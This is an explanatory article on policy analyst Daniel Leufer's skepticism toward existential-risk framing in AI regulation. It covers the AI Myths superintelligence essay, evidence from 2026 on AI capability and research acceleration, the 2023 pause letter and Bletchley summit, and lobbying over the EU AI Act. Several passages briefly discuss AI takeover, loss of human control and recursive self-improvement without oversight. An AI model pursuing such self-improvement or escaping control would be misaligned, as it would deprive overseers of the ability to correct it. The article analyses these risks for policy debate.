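# Daniel Leufer's skepticism of existential-risk framing in AI policy

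## Leufer's background and his case against superintelligence, 2019–2022

Daniel Leufer is a policy analyst in Brussels who objects to letting warnings of human extinction steer the regulation of artificial intelligence. He has a doctorate in philosophy from KU Leuven and works for Access Now, an international organisation that campaigns for digital rights. According to his Access Now author page, *Daniel Leufer*, he leads its policy work on emerging technologies and deals mainly with AI, facial recognition and biometrics (the measurement of bodies to identify or sort people). The page also lists him as a member of the OECD's expert group on AI futures.

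Leufer has joined a dispute about existential risk and present harms from AI. Existential risk in this context is the risk that AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as wrongful accusations of fraud, biased policing and surveillance. People who worry about existential risk often reason from superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best human minds across very many fields and that its makers might be unable to control. Leufer approached the debate from a concern with present harms, and he first encountered superintelligence as one item on a list of misconceptions that were getting in the way of his work.

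### The AI Myths project

The list goes back to a 2019 session in Tunis at RightsCon, Access Now's conference on human rights and technology. In Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, a first-person post from the time he joined the staff, Leufer recalls that people from civil society, governments, companies and international institutions met there to better coordinate their work on AI and human rights. They found that they all spent a great deal of time refuting misconceptions, explaining what the vague term "artificial intelligence" covers, and answering the claim that any regulation would kill innovation.

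Leufer was then applying for a fellowship from the Mozilla Foundation and the Ford Foundation, and he proposed to debunk AI myths. Access Now hosted him as a Mozilla Fellow from October 2019 to July 2020. He ran a survey, published a call for submissions, consulted outside experts, and launched the website AI Myths at RightsCon 2020 with material on eight misconceptions. The Mozilla Foundation's biography page, *Daniel Leufer*, describes the site as the work of his fellowship.

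Leufer, a human-rights campaigner, argues in the post that loose talk about AI does practical damage by leading people to overestimate it. "AI" can mean the autocomplete in an email program or a camera network that recognises faces in the street, so an opponent of safeguards can defend the cameras by praising customer-service chatbots. The belief that AI can solve any problem also helps companies sell systems that cannot work. His example is the São Paulo metro, where the operator ViaQuatro installed software that was supposed to detect passengers' emotion, age and gender. Access Now submitted an expert opinion in the court case in June 2020, arguing that no scientific evidence supports reading emotions from faces and that nobody can detect gender from video, because facial features do not determine it.

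The same post sets out what Access Now wanted in place of the hype. It had published a report on human rights and AI in 2018, and with Amnesty International it led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. It distrusted voluntary ethics guidelines, which companies have little incentive to follow. When the European Commission consulted on a white paper on AI, Access Now asked it to ban uses for which no safeguard or remedy could be enough, and joined other groups in the European Digital Rights network in demanding an end to biometric processing in public spaces. A year later, in 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets duties according to the risk of a use or model.

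### The essay on superintelligence

One of the eight myths is titled "Superintelligence is coming soon". The essay about it has no byline and uses "we" throughout. Leufer developed the site and refers to another of its essays, on the meaning of the term AI, as his own. It is therefore fair to treat the superintelligence essay as his project's position, but not to attribute every sentence to him.

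AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* criticizes misleading presentations of speculation, though not science fiction itself. It also objects to treating the dangers of today's AI as short-term matters that pale beside existential risk. This objection is an early, brief form of the displacement argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention and political effort away from present harms. The essay gives no evidence for that claim and focuses instead on whether superintelligence is a credible prospect in the first place.

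They begin with definitions. If superintelligence just means exceeding human ability, a pocket calculator qualifies because it beats everyone at arithmetic, and dogs qualify because they are better at finding smuggled drugs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw this difficulty, and in his book *Superintelligence* he reserved the word for intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds "across many very general cognitive domains". The writers recognise that the calculator objection therefore works against careless uses of the word but not against Bostrom's definition. They use it to show that the whole argument depends on the word "general".

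Their main distinction is between general AI, which could do or learn to do any task that a human can, and the narrow AI that existed in 2020, which played Go or sorted images into categories. They write that narrow systems are typically useless for any other task, and that a small change in the rules, to which a person would easily adapt, is enough to defeat them. Researchers had aspired to general AI since the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, whose organisers assumed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. The writers find that assumption debatable, but grant that if intelligence is a form of computation, machines could in principle match and surpass it. They claim only that nobody had superintelligence or was close to it, not that it is impossible.

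They then turn to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has forecast human-level AI by 2029 and a "Singularity" by 2045, in which people merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. Kurzweil ties the 2029 date to the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a tester exchange text messages with a human and a machine and try to tell which is which. The writers object that passing the test would most likely show that someone had designed a system to excel at deceiving testers, which is one more narrow skill. This objection works against Kurzweil's yardstick but not against Bostrom, whose definition involves no Turing test and who, as they note, declines to give a date.

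The mathematician I. J. Good made the more serious opposing argument in a paper that the writers date to 1963 (it appeared in print in 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good expected this to produce an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

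The writers' rebuttal relies almost entirely on François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher who had published an essay called *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet first argues that intelligence is always fitted to a setting. An octopus is good at living as an octopus, and a human brain transplanted into its body would probably fail at this despite its greater computing power. By the same reasoning, a superhuman brain in a human body, in the present world, would achieve about as much as a smart person does. If it could achieve more, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional control over their surroundings and would be solving the major outstanding problems, and Chollet says they do not.

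This inference is weaker than it looks, because it moves from small differences among human beings to a difference that might be very large. It also assumes a single brain in a single body. The writers have just reported that Bostrom counts sheer speed and the pooling of many lesser intelligences among the ways of outperforming humans, but they do not return to either.

Chollet's second point is that human problem-solving, including the design of AI, depends mostly on external tools that people build collectively. Those tools have long been improving one another without any explosion, and brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Better brains would meet rising resistance from everything around them, or as Chollet puts it, "Exponential progress, meet exponential friction." The writers illustrate this with economic inequality and the climate crisis, which do not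 persist for lack of IQ, and conclude that AI will bring large but gradual improvements.

This argument conflates the claim that cleverer machines would not settle political conflicts with the claim that they would not much speed up the making of still cleverer machines. The first claim is plausible, and Good could accept it, because his loop requires only that the second be false.

The writers end by conceding that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligence, since an unprecedented leap could surprise the skeptics. They then joke that a superintelligence may already be hiding on Earth and playing the stock market, or that an alien one may be on its way. The joke is gentler than Leufer's own writing had become by 2024, but with it the writers treat every claim that cannot be ruled out as equally idle. By late 2026, researchers could measure some of the things that had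 looked like idle speculation in 2020.

### The argument against the evidence of 2026

The claim that AI systems are narrow, useless outside a single task, no longer holds. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that formats legal documents, navigates a Texas government website and builds a 3D model of a car's transmission. An OpenAI employee also connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and after five iterations it produced a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image.

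In November, a harder test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice episodes per task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then scored on ten new scenes. Each scene had a different room, lighting, layout and task details. This comes close to directly testing the brittleness that the AI Myths writers described. GPT-6.2, a later version of Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, with perfect scores for playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor.

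The same experiment bears on Chollet's octopus because it puts a general model into a body it is not innately adapted to. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Outside simulation, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot controllers, ahead of every system built specially for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Setting still matters a good deal, as Chollet held, but it does not confine a model to the setting it came from.

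A later proof bears on Chollet's remark about major outstanding problems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He produced it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, as Faisal reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its mathematical library, certify the proof as correct. Dozens of their members had compiled it, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it.

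That is a major outstanding problem by anyone's standard. It also has about as few practical obstacles as a problem can have, since nobody has to wait for an experiment or persuade an institution, and a machine can check the answer within a day. The proof weakens the picture of AI as a set of narrow tools, but it is much weaker evidence of how AI performs when it does face such obstacles.

AI research is a better place to look for friction, because it is the one activity that Good's loop requires. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published pretraining loss figures for 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, before later stages teach it to reason and assist, so lower is better. Cotra,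 Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The logarithmic measure fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

Steadily mounting friction should bend such a curve the other way. Still, one steep stretch is not a runaway process, and there are several reasons for caution:

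- The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. On this account the jump is a catch-up that need not recur.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the measure barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because the progress of that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also passes on a worry of the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and thinks this possible but unlikely.
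- According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR itself has noted that two broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend.
- In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group does find an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on a test that allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools.

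A study of whether AI is speeding up the people who build it is more telling for Chollet. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

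If the central estimate is even roughly right, Chollet was wrong that brainpower is not a significant bottleneck in designing AI, because adding a machine substitute for it sped up the work. That doesn't settle whether the speed-up will feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort yields more capable models. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than before, but the second only slightly stronger, because experiments need computing power as well as ideas. A shortage of computing power could cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable", and the evidence could still go either way. Friction therefore survives as a narrower objection, based on a possible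 shortage of one input rather than Chollet's general law of resistance.

People inside the industry now take the prospect of AI improving itself seriously. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. METR is less alarmed by the models it has reviewed so far. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

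These measurements do not settle whether an AI would take control from people. A model can be general without wanting to take control or being able to, and faster research does not change that. But AI Myths gave only one reason to dismiss takeover, that nothing capable of it was in prospect, and that reason is much weaker than it was in 2020. It also quoted Good's statement that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but did not discuss that condition.

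## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, 2023

In 2020 the AI Myths essay on superintelligence ended with a joke. By the end of 2023 more than 30,000 people had signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, the heads of leading AI companies had endorsed a warning about human extinction, and the British government had held an international summit on the most capable models.

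Leufer has no known interview, press quote or post about the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit. The texts on his Access Now author page from July 2023 to July 2024 deal mainly with the AI Act, biometrics, election disinformation and Israel's use of AI in Gaza, and none is about the summit. He did sign a policy brief in April 2023. The only other evidence of his views on these events is Access Now's position, which he may have helped shape but which the organisation published in its own name.

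### The pause letter and the brief Leufer signed

In an open letter released on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk was among the first to sign, and the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) puts the number of signatories at more than 30,000 by September. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but also whether it should let machines spread propaganda and automate away jobs.

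Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, objected that a focus on hypothetical and long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The institute reproduced her remarks in *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*. She was more worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the American market, that many creative workers would lose their jobs, and that companies were exaggerating what their products could do.

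The letter did not distract legislators in Brussels from regulating. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that the European Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium. They were instead preparing to add general-purpose AI, meaning models with many possible uses, to the law they were already drafting.

Leufer's brief, published the same day, addressed that question. The Commission's 2021 proposal attached most duties to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A model with no fixed use therefore did not fall under them, and its developer would become responsible only by substantially adapting it for a high-risk purpose. The Council, which represents the EU's national governments, had since proposed duties for developers, but a developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions, as long as it had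 no good reason to expect misuse.

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, called this exception a dangerous loophole. They argued that some harms arise when a developer collects data and trains a model, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Models reproduce hate speech from their training data and memorise phone numbers and medical documents. A small company that builds a product on such a model usually cannot inspect the data or repair the fault, yet a disclaimer would leave it liable. The signatories wanted developers to have duties from data collection onwards, and a definition that covered not only chatbots but also image recognition and statistical models that allocate welfare benefits. They also warned against narrow tests that a company could pass as a formality.

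These are concerns about present harms, but the signatories were on different sides of the dispute over extinction. Leufer signed as an individual (Access Now is not among the institutional signatories), as did Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, two prominent critics of the AI industry. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI also signed. Discussion of the brief had begun before ChatGPT appeared, Myers West told Hendrix (2023) in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, so the brief was not a hurried answer to the pause letter.

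The alliance made sense because one legal duty can address both concerns. A rule requiring developers to document and test a model before release helps a patient whose records are in the training data, and it gives a regulator an early view of a model that might be dangerous for other reasons. Leufer and Hendrycks could both want that rule even if they disagreed completely about how likely extinction was.

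### Access Now's explainer and the extinction statement

Access Now set out its own position on 24 May 2023 in an explainer titled *What you need to know about generative AI and human rights*. Neither the explainer nor Access Now's listing of it shows an author. At the end, the explainer recommends AI Myths as the work of "Access Now's very own Daniel Leufer", which suggests that he did not write it himself. It is best read as the organisation's statement.

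In it, Access Now denied that systems such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard were conscious or anywhere near superintelligent, and saw "no danger of them seizing power and eliminating humanity". It compared the models to a phone's predictive text, saying that they respond to a prompt with plausible words they do not understand. The writers had asked ChatGPT for Access Now's most relevant publications on AI, and only one of the five titles it produced was real.

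The denial was reasonable as a description of the models of May 2023. But it did not answer the pause letter, whose signatories worried about more powerful successors to GPT-4 and had asked laboratories to stop training them. The comparison with a phone gives little guidance about those systems. Later language models helped prove theorems and control simulated robots.

The explainer is stronger on harm. Access Now gave four examples that it thought deserved the attention going to extinction:

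- software, supposedly for raising productivity, that lets employers keep workers under surveillance;
- fraud-detection systems that wrongly label innocent welfare claimants as fraudsters;
- automated translation, used to cut corners, that puts refugees at risk;
- systems that reinforce violent and discriminatory policing of people of colour.

None of these depends on a model more powerful than GPT-4, so a six-month pause would have left all four unchanged. That largely explains why a human-rights organisation found the debate about a pause irrelevant. Access Now expected generative AI to add to the list, for example by making disinformation cheaper to produce, and to help large technology companies consolidate their power.

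Its remedies were to ban applications that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights and to have developers comply with human-rights standards and existing law. It saw no strong call at the time to ban generative models as such. But it also quoted the researchers Deborah Raji and Abeba Birhane, who hold that products which fail the people most likely to be harmed "do not deserve widespread release". Taken literally, that standard could keep a model off the market for much longer than six months. It would restrict a model for failing to protect particular people, whereas the pause letter would restrict it for its level of capability.

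Six days later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on severe risks from AI, released a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show how many experts shared it. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including top executives from three of the leading AI companies. Unlike the pause letter, the statement contained no demand, so executives could sign it without changing anything their companies did.

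Access Now seems not to have responded to the statement, but another human-rights organisation, Amnesty International, did. *Global: Companies must act now* (Amnesty International, 2023) observed that the people warning about the end of civilisation were themselves responsible for the technology, and that their companies had the power to prevent harm. It asked the companies to carry out human-rights due diligence, in which a company identifies, prevents and reduces the damage its products may do. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" and called the statement a form of bluffing, though he told Popular Science, for *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, that most of them meant well.

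### The Bletchley summit and the letter to Sunak

UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments, companies and researchers to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Sunak called existential risk "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", Computer Weekly reported. He still focused the summit on catastrophic outcomes because they would be so serious if they happened. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and said this was more funding for AI safety than any other country had provided.

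The countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes it as a shared recognition of AI's opportunities and risks and of the need to work together on frontier safety. In the declaration, the countries also acknowledged that bias, privacy and human rights need attention. According to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to give governments deeper access to their models as part of a plan to test them before release. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair a report on the state of AI science. The summit did not aim to produce binding regulation.

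On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Access Now joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter to Sunak, coordinated by the campaign Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn gives the main passages in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories complained that the summit was taking place behind closed doors, that it focused too much on "speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, and that the companies that built those systems were now trying to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they said, people were being fired by algorithm and unfairly profiled for loans by identity or postcode, and police forces were using discredited software to predict crime.

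Part of this complaint was about who was included. The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that the involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". That wording is fair, because some groups did attend. On the first day, civil-society participants at the summit issued a communiqué, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) introduces as a call to regulate well-established harms rather than focus narrowly on frontier models. The passage in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* lists software that influences workers' pay, automated decisions about social benefits, and biometrics in migration, security and schools. The communiqué's signatories asked governments to address the full range of risks, which would include those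 of frontier models.

In the letter to Sunak, the signatories made a similar concession. After listing the present harms, they wrote that tackling them successfully "will lay the foundations for managing future risks". They therefore accepted that there were future risks to manage and disputed only the order of work. Their claim is plausible, because a regulator that has learned to inspect a welfare algorithm has staff, legal powers and habits that it can use on a more dangerous system. But if work on one kind of risk helps with the other, the two are not simply rivals, and work on future risks could also help with present harms. A government that obtains access to frontier models out of fear of catastrophe might also be able to check them for bias.

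The summit did not stop Leufer from working on present harms. Eight days before the letter to Sunak, Access Now published an open letter, listed on his author page, that urged the European Parliament to regulate AI in policing, migration and national security. It is harder to tell whether the summit made lawmakers less willing to listen.

### Does one kind of risk displace the other?

According to the displacement argument, warnings of extinction attract the attention of the press, the public and politicians, and because that attention is limited, people whom AI systems already harm lose protection they would otherwise have had.

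Some critics also claim that the warnings are meant to distract. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, describes a speech in Berlin in which Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, saw them as an attempt to divert attention from bias, disinformation and mass surveillance. The argument does not depend on intent, because if attention is scarce, sincere warnings can use it up just as cynical ones can.

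There is good evidence that the warnings won attention. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* points out that American government documents from 2016 and European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement. Sunak's agenda for Bletchley also shows this attention. But the displacement argument requires evidence that politicians neglected another risk as a result, not just that they added one to their list.

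When the extinction statement came out, Hendrycks replied to critics that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. By signing the April brief, he had already backed a law aimed at present harms, which gives his reply some weight. So does the fact that the Parliament's negotiators kept drafting rules for general-purpose AI while the pause letter was in the news.

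Hendrycks's reply works better for a whole society than for a single institution. A country can employ some people to prepare for pandemics and others to inspect restaurants, but a two-day summit has limited time and seats, and the letter to Sunak was about who got them. Hendrycks showed that one concern need not displace another, but not whether that happened at Bletchley.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different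 risks.

The catastrophic headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not lower their concern about bias or disinformation, as they should have if worry were a fixed quantity. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is consistent with the American polls in 2023, noted by Meyer, in which a large majority saw an existential threat, because people can believe in a distant danger and still worry more about a near one.

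This is strong evidence against the popular form of the displacement argument, in which frightening stories make the public forget about discrimination. The sample is large, and because the headlines were assigned at random, differences between groups probably come from the headlines. The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because participants read only a few headlines in a survey.

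They also cannot show what happens in a ministry. A survey respondent can be very worried about two things at once, but a minister who spends a morning on frontier models cannot spend that morning on welfare algorithms. Invitations and budgets are also limited. Public concern about bias could stay steady even if every seat at a meeting went to someone who worked on extinction. But a minister drawn in by talk of catastrophe might also create an office that later deals with ordinary harms.

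To test the most important part of the displacement argument, researchers would have to compare committee time, invitations to hearings, and funding for equality and data-protection regulators before and after the spring of 2023. They would then have to estimate what those figures would have been without the warnings, which is difficult. Sunak's £100 million, for example, supports the argument if the Treasury would otherwise have spent some of it on enforcing workers' rights, but not if it would otherwise have spent nothing on AI. The critics of 2023 gave examples of present harms and skewed guest lists, but made no such comparison.

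A milder version of the argument avoids some of the difficulty. AlgorithmWatch, which had also signed the April brief, takes long-term risks seriously in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus. It objects that extreme positions get "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need governing. One can accept this claim about proportion without believing that every hour spent on extinction is taken from the victims of a fraud algorithm.

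Even if policymakers and the public paid less attention to extinction, they might not pay more to those victims. In the same week as Whittaker's speech, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay that also dismissed the fear of extinction as unscientific. Meyer recounts that Andreessen was equally dismissive of worries about bias and hate speech, and wanted everyone to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can".

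## Company lobbying and the EU AI Act, 2023–2024

Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction, so nobody could accuse him of using it for profit. The industry-interest argument concerns executives who endorse that fear. Critics who make the argument usually combine three claims:

- Extinction warnings advertise AI, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful.
- They steer lawmakers away from products already on sale and towards future models, under rules that the companies help to write.
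- The companies that call for regulation in public resist binding duties on what they sell now.

In June 2023, Leufer commented to TIME magazine on a document that OpenAI had sent to EU officials while legislators were deciding who should be responsible for general-purpose AI. His comments are relevant to the companies' resistance to binding obligations.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

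Legislators had to decide whether to place duties on the makers of AI models too, or only on businesses that put the models to high-risk uses, such as marking exams or ranking job applicants. Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME that Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on the businesses applying the models. The US government also opposed duties on makers. In a paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), it warned that full risk-management duties would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a maker may not know where its model ends up. This objection has some merit, since a company that sells a language model cannot arrange human oversight in a hospital that uses the model without its knowledge.

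Ten civil-society organisations, including Access Now, took the opposing view in *Call for better protections of people affected at the source*, a letter to the European Parliament dated 25 October 2022. They proposed assigning each duty to whoever could perform it. Makers would manage risks, check their data, and document and test their models. Businesses using the models would arrange human oversight, keep logs and run extra tests for their own purpose. The signatories pointed out that a few rich companies make the models and that hundreds of applications can depend on one of them, so a fault in the model turns up in every application. This division answers much of the American objection, since a hospital using a model would arrange its own human oversight.

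### OpenAI's white paper

Commission records that Perrigo obtained under freedom-of-information rules show that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and expressed concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. OpenAI followed up in September with a seven-page white paper. When TIME published the paper on 20 June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spent a month touring capitals and calling for global regulation of AI. He had also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, and then withdrawn the threat.

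In the white paper, OpenAI wrote that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked for four main changes:

- Under the Council's draft, a maker that had ruled out high-risk uses still lost its exemption if it had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to delete that condition. A maker would instead keep the exemption by periodically assessing possible misuse and taking reasonable measures against it.
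- A draft report in the Parliament classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text for a human's. OpenAI wanted to drop this clause and rely on the Act's separate duty to disclose AI-generated content.
- A system that changed substantially would need a new conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, as long as the maker reversed any that turned out to do harm.
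- In education and employment, OpenAI wanted the high-risk category to cover only systems with a material effect on a person's opportunities. Drafting a job description or an exam question for a human to edit would not count.

Some of this was sensible. OpenAI pointed out that a company that loses its exemption once it has reason to expect misuse has a motive not to look for it. But OpenAI was asking to widen an exemption that Leufer and the other signatories of the April 2023 brief already considered a dangerous loophole.

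Perrigo asked Leufer to review the paper. Leufer replied, "What they're saying is basically: trust us to self-regulate." He found it confusing that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but refused when someone proposed making those measures a legal minimum.

This is a mostly fair description of the paper's effect. OpenAI would have judged its own precautions reasonable and so avoided the high-risk requirements. Leufer's remark about a legal minimum is less fair, because OpenAI proposed making assessment and mitigation legal conditions of the exemption. Those conditions are a minimum, though a low one, and OpenAI would have been the first to decide what "reasonable" meant.

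The text that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 suited OpenAI in several ways. Legislators had dropped the clause on human-like text and earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. Instead, makers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data, had a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal content and disclosing the use of copyrighted material. Leufer also pointed to a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions, which he said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

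OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its overview, that the Act had since changed a great deal, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. The company had also favoured the separate category for foundation models.

OpenAI's paper may not be why the company got something close to what it asked for, since larger companies and the US government were pushing for similar changes. The Parliament's text was also stricter on makers than the Commission's 2021 proposal.

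The white paper is still good evidence that OpenAI resisted binding duties shortly before its chief executive became a prominent advocate of regulation. But it cannot be evidence that anyone used the warnings of 2023 to weaken the law, because OpenAI sent it six months before the pause letter and eight months before the extinction statement. OpenAI mentions its mission of building safe artificial general intelligence in the paper, but bases its arguments on job descriptions, deepfakes and hate speech, never on extinction. Leufer did not mention extinction either in the remarks that TIME printed.

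### From the Parliament's text to the final Act

After the Parliament made clear that it would regulate foundation models, companies turned to the Commission and national governments. Bram Vranken of the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory calculated in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings about AI in 2023 were with industry. For members of the Parliament, the share was 66%, up from 56% in 2019–2022. The French company Mistral AI put a former minister, Cédric O, in charge of its EU relations, and he helped start an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, in which 150 European companies complained that the Parliament would heavily regulate foundation models "regardless of their use cases".

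Counts of meetings measure access rather than influence, but the companies found powerful allies. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models and halted the negotiations, according to Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023).

The lobbying that Vranken describes relied on innovation, competitiveness and European technological sovereignty. Extinction would have been an awkward argument for these companies because it supports placing duties on powerful models themselves, whatever their use, and the companies wanted the law to regulate only uses.

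The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session, and the Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, explain that the final text no longer has a separate category for foundation models. Instead, it covers general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

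All makers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of the most advanced models must also address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

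The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent makers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

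The companies that wanted no duties on models therefore lost, though not badly. Matthias Spielkamp, director of AlgorithmWatch, called the final provisions "rather minimal" when negotiators announced the deal. His organisation had wanted much more, including protection for the click workers who help build the models and accountability for every company in the supply chain.

### Access Now's verdicts

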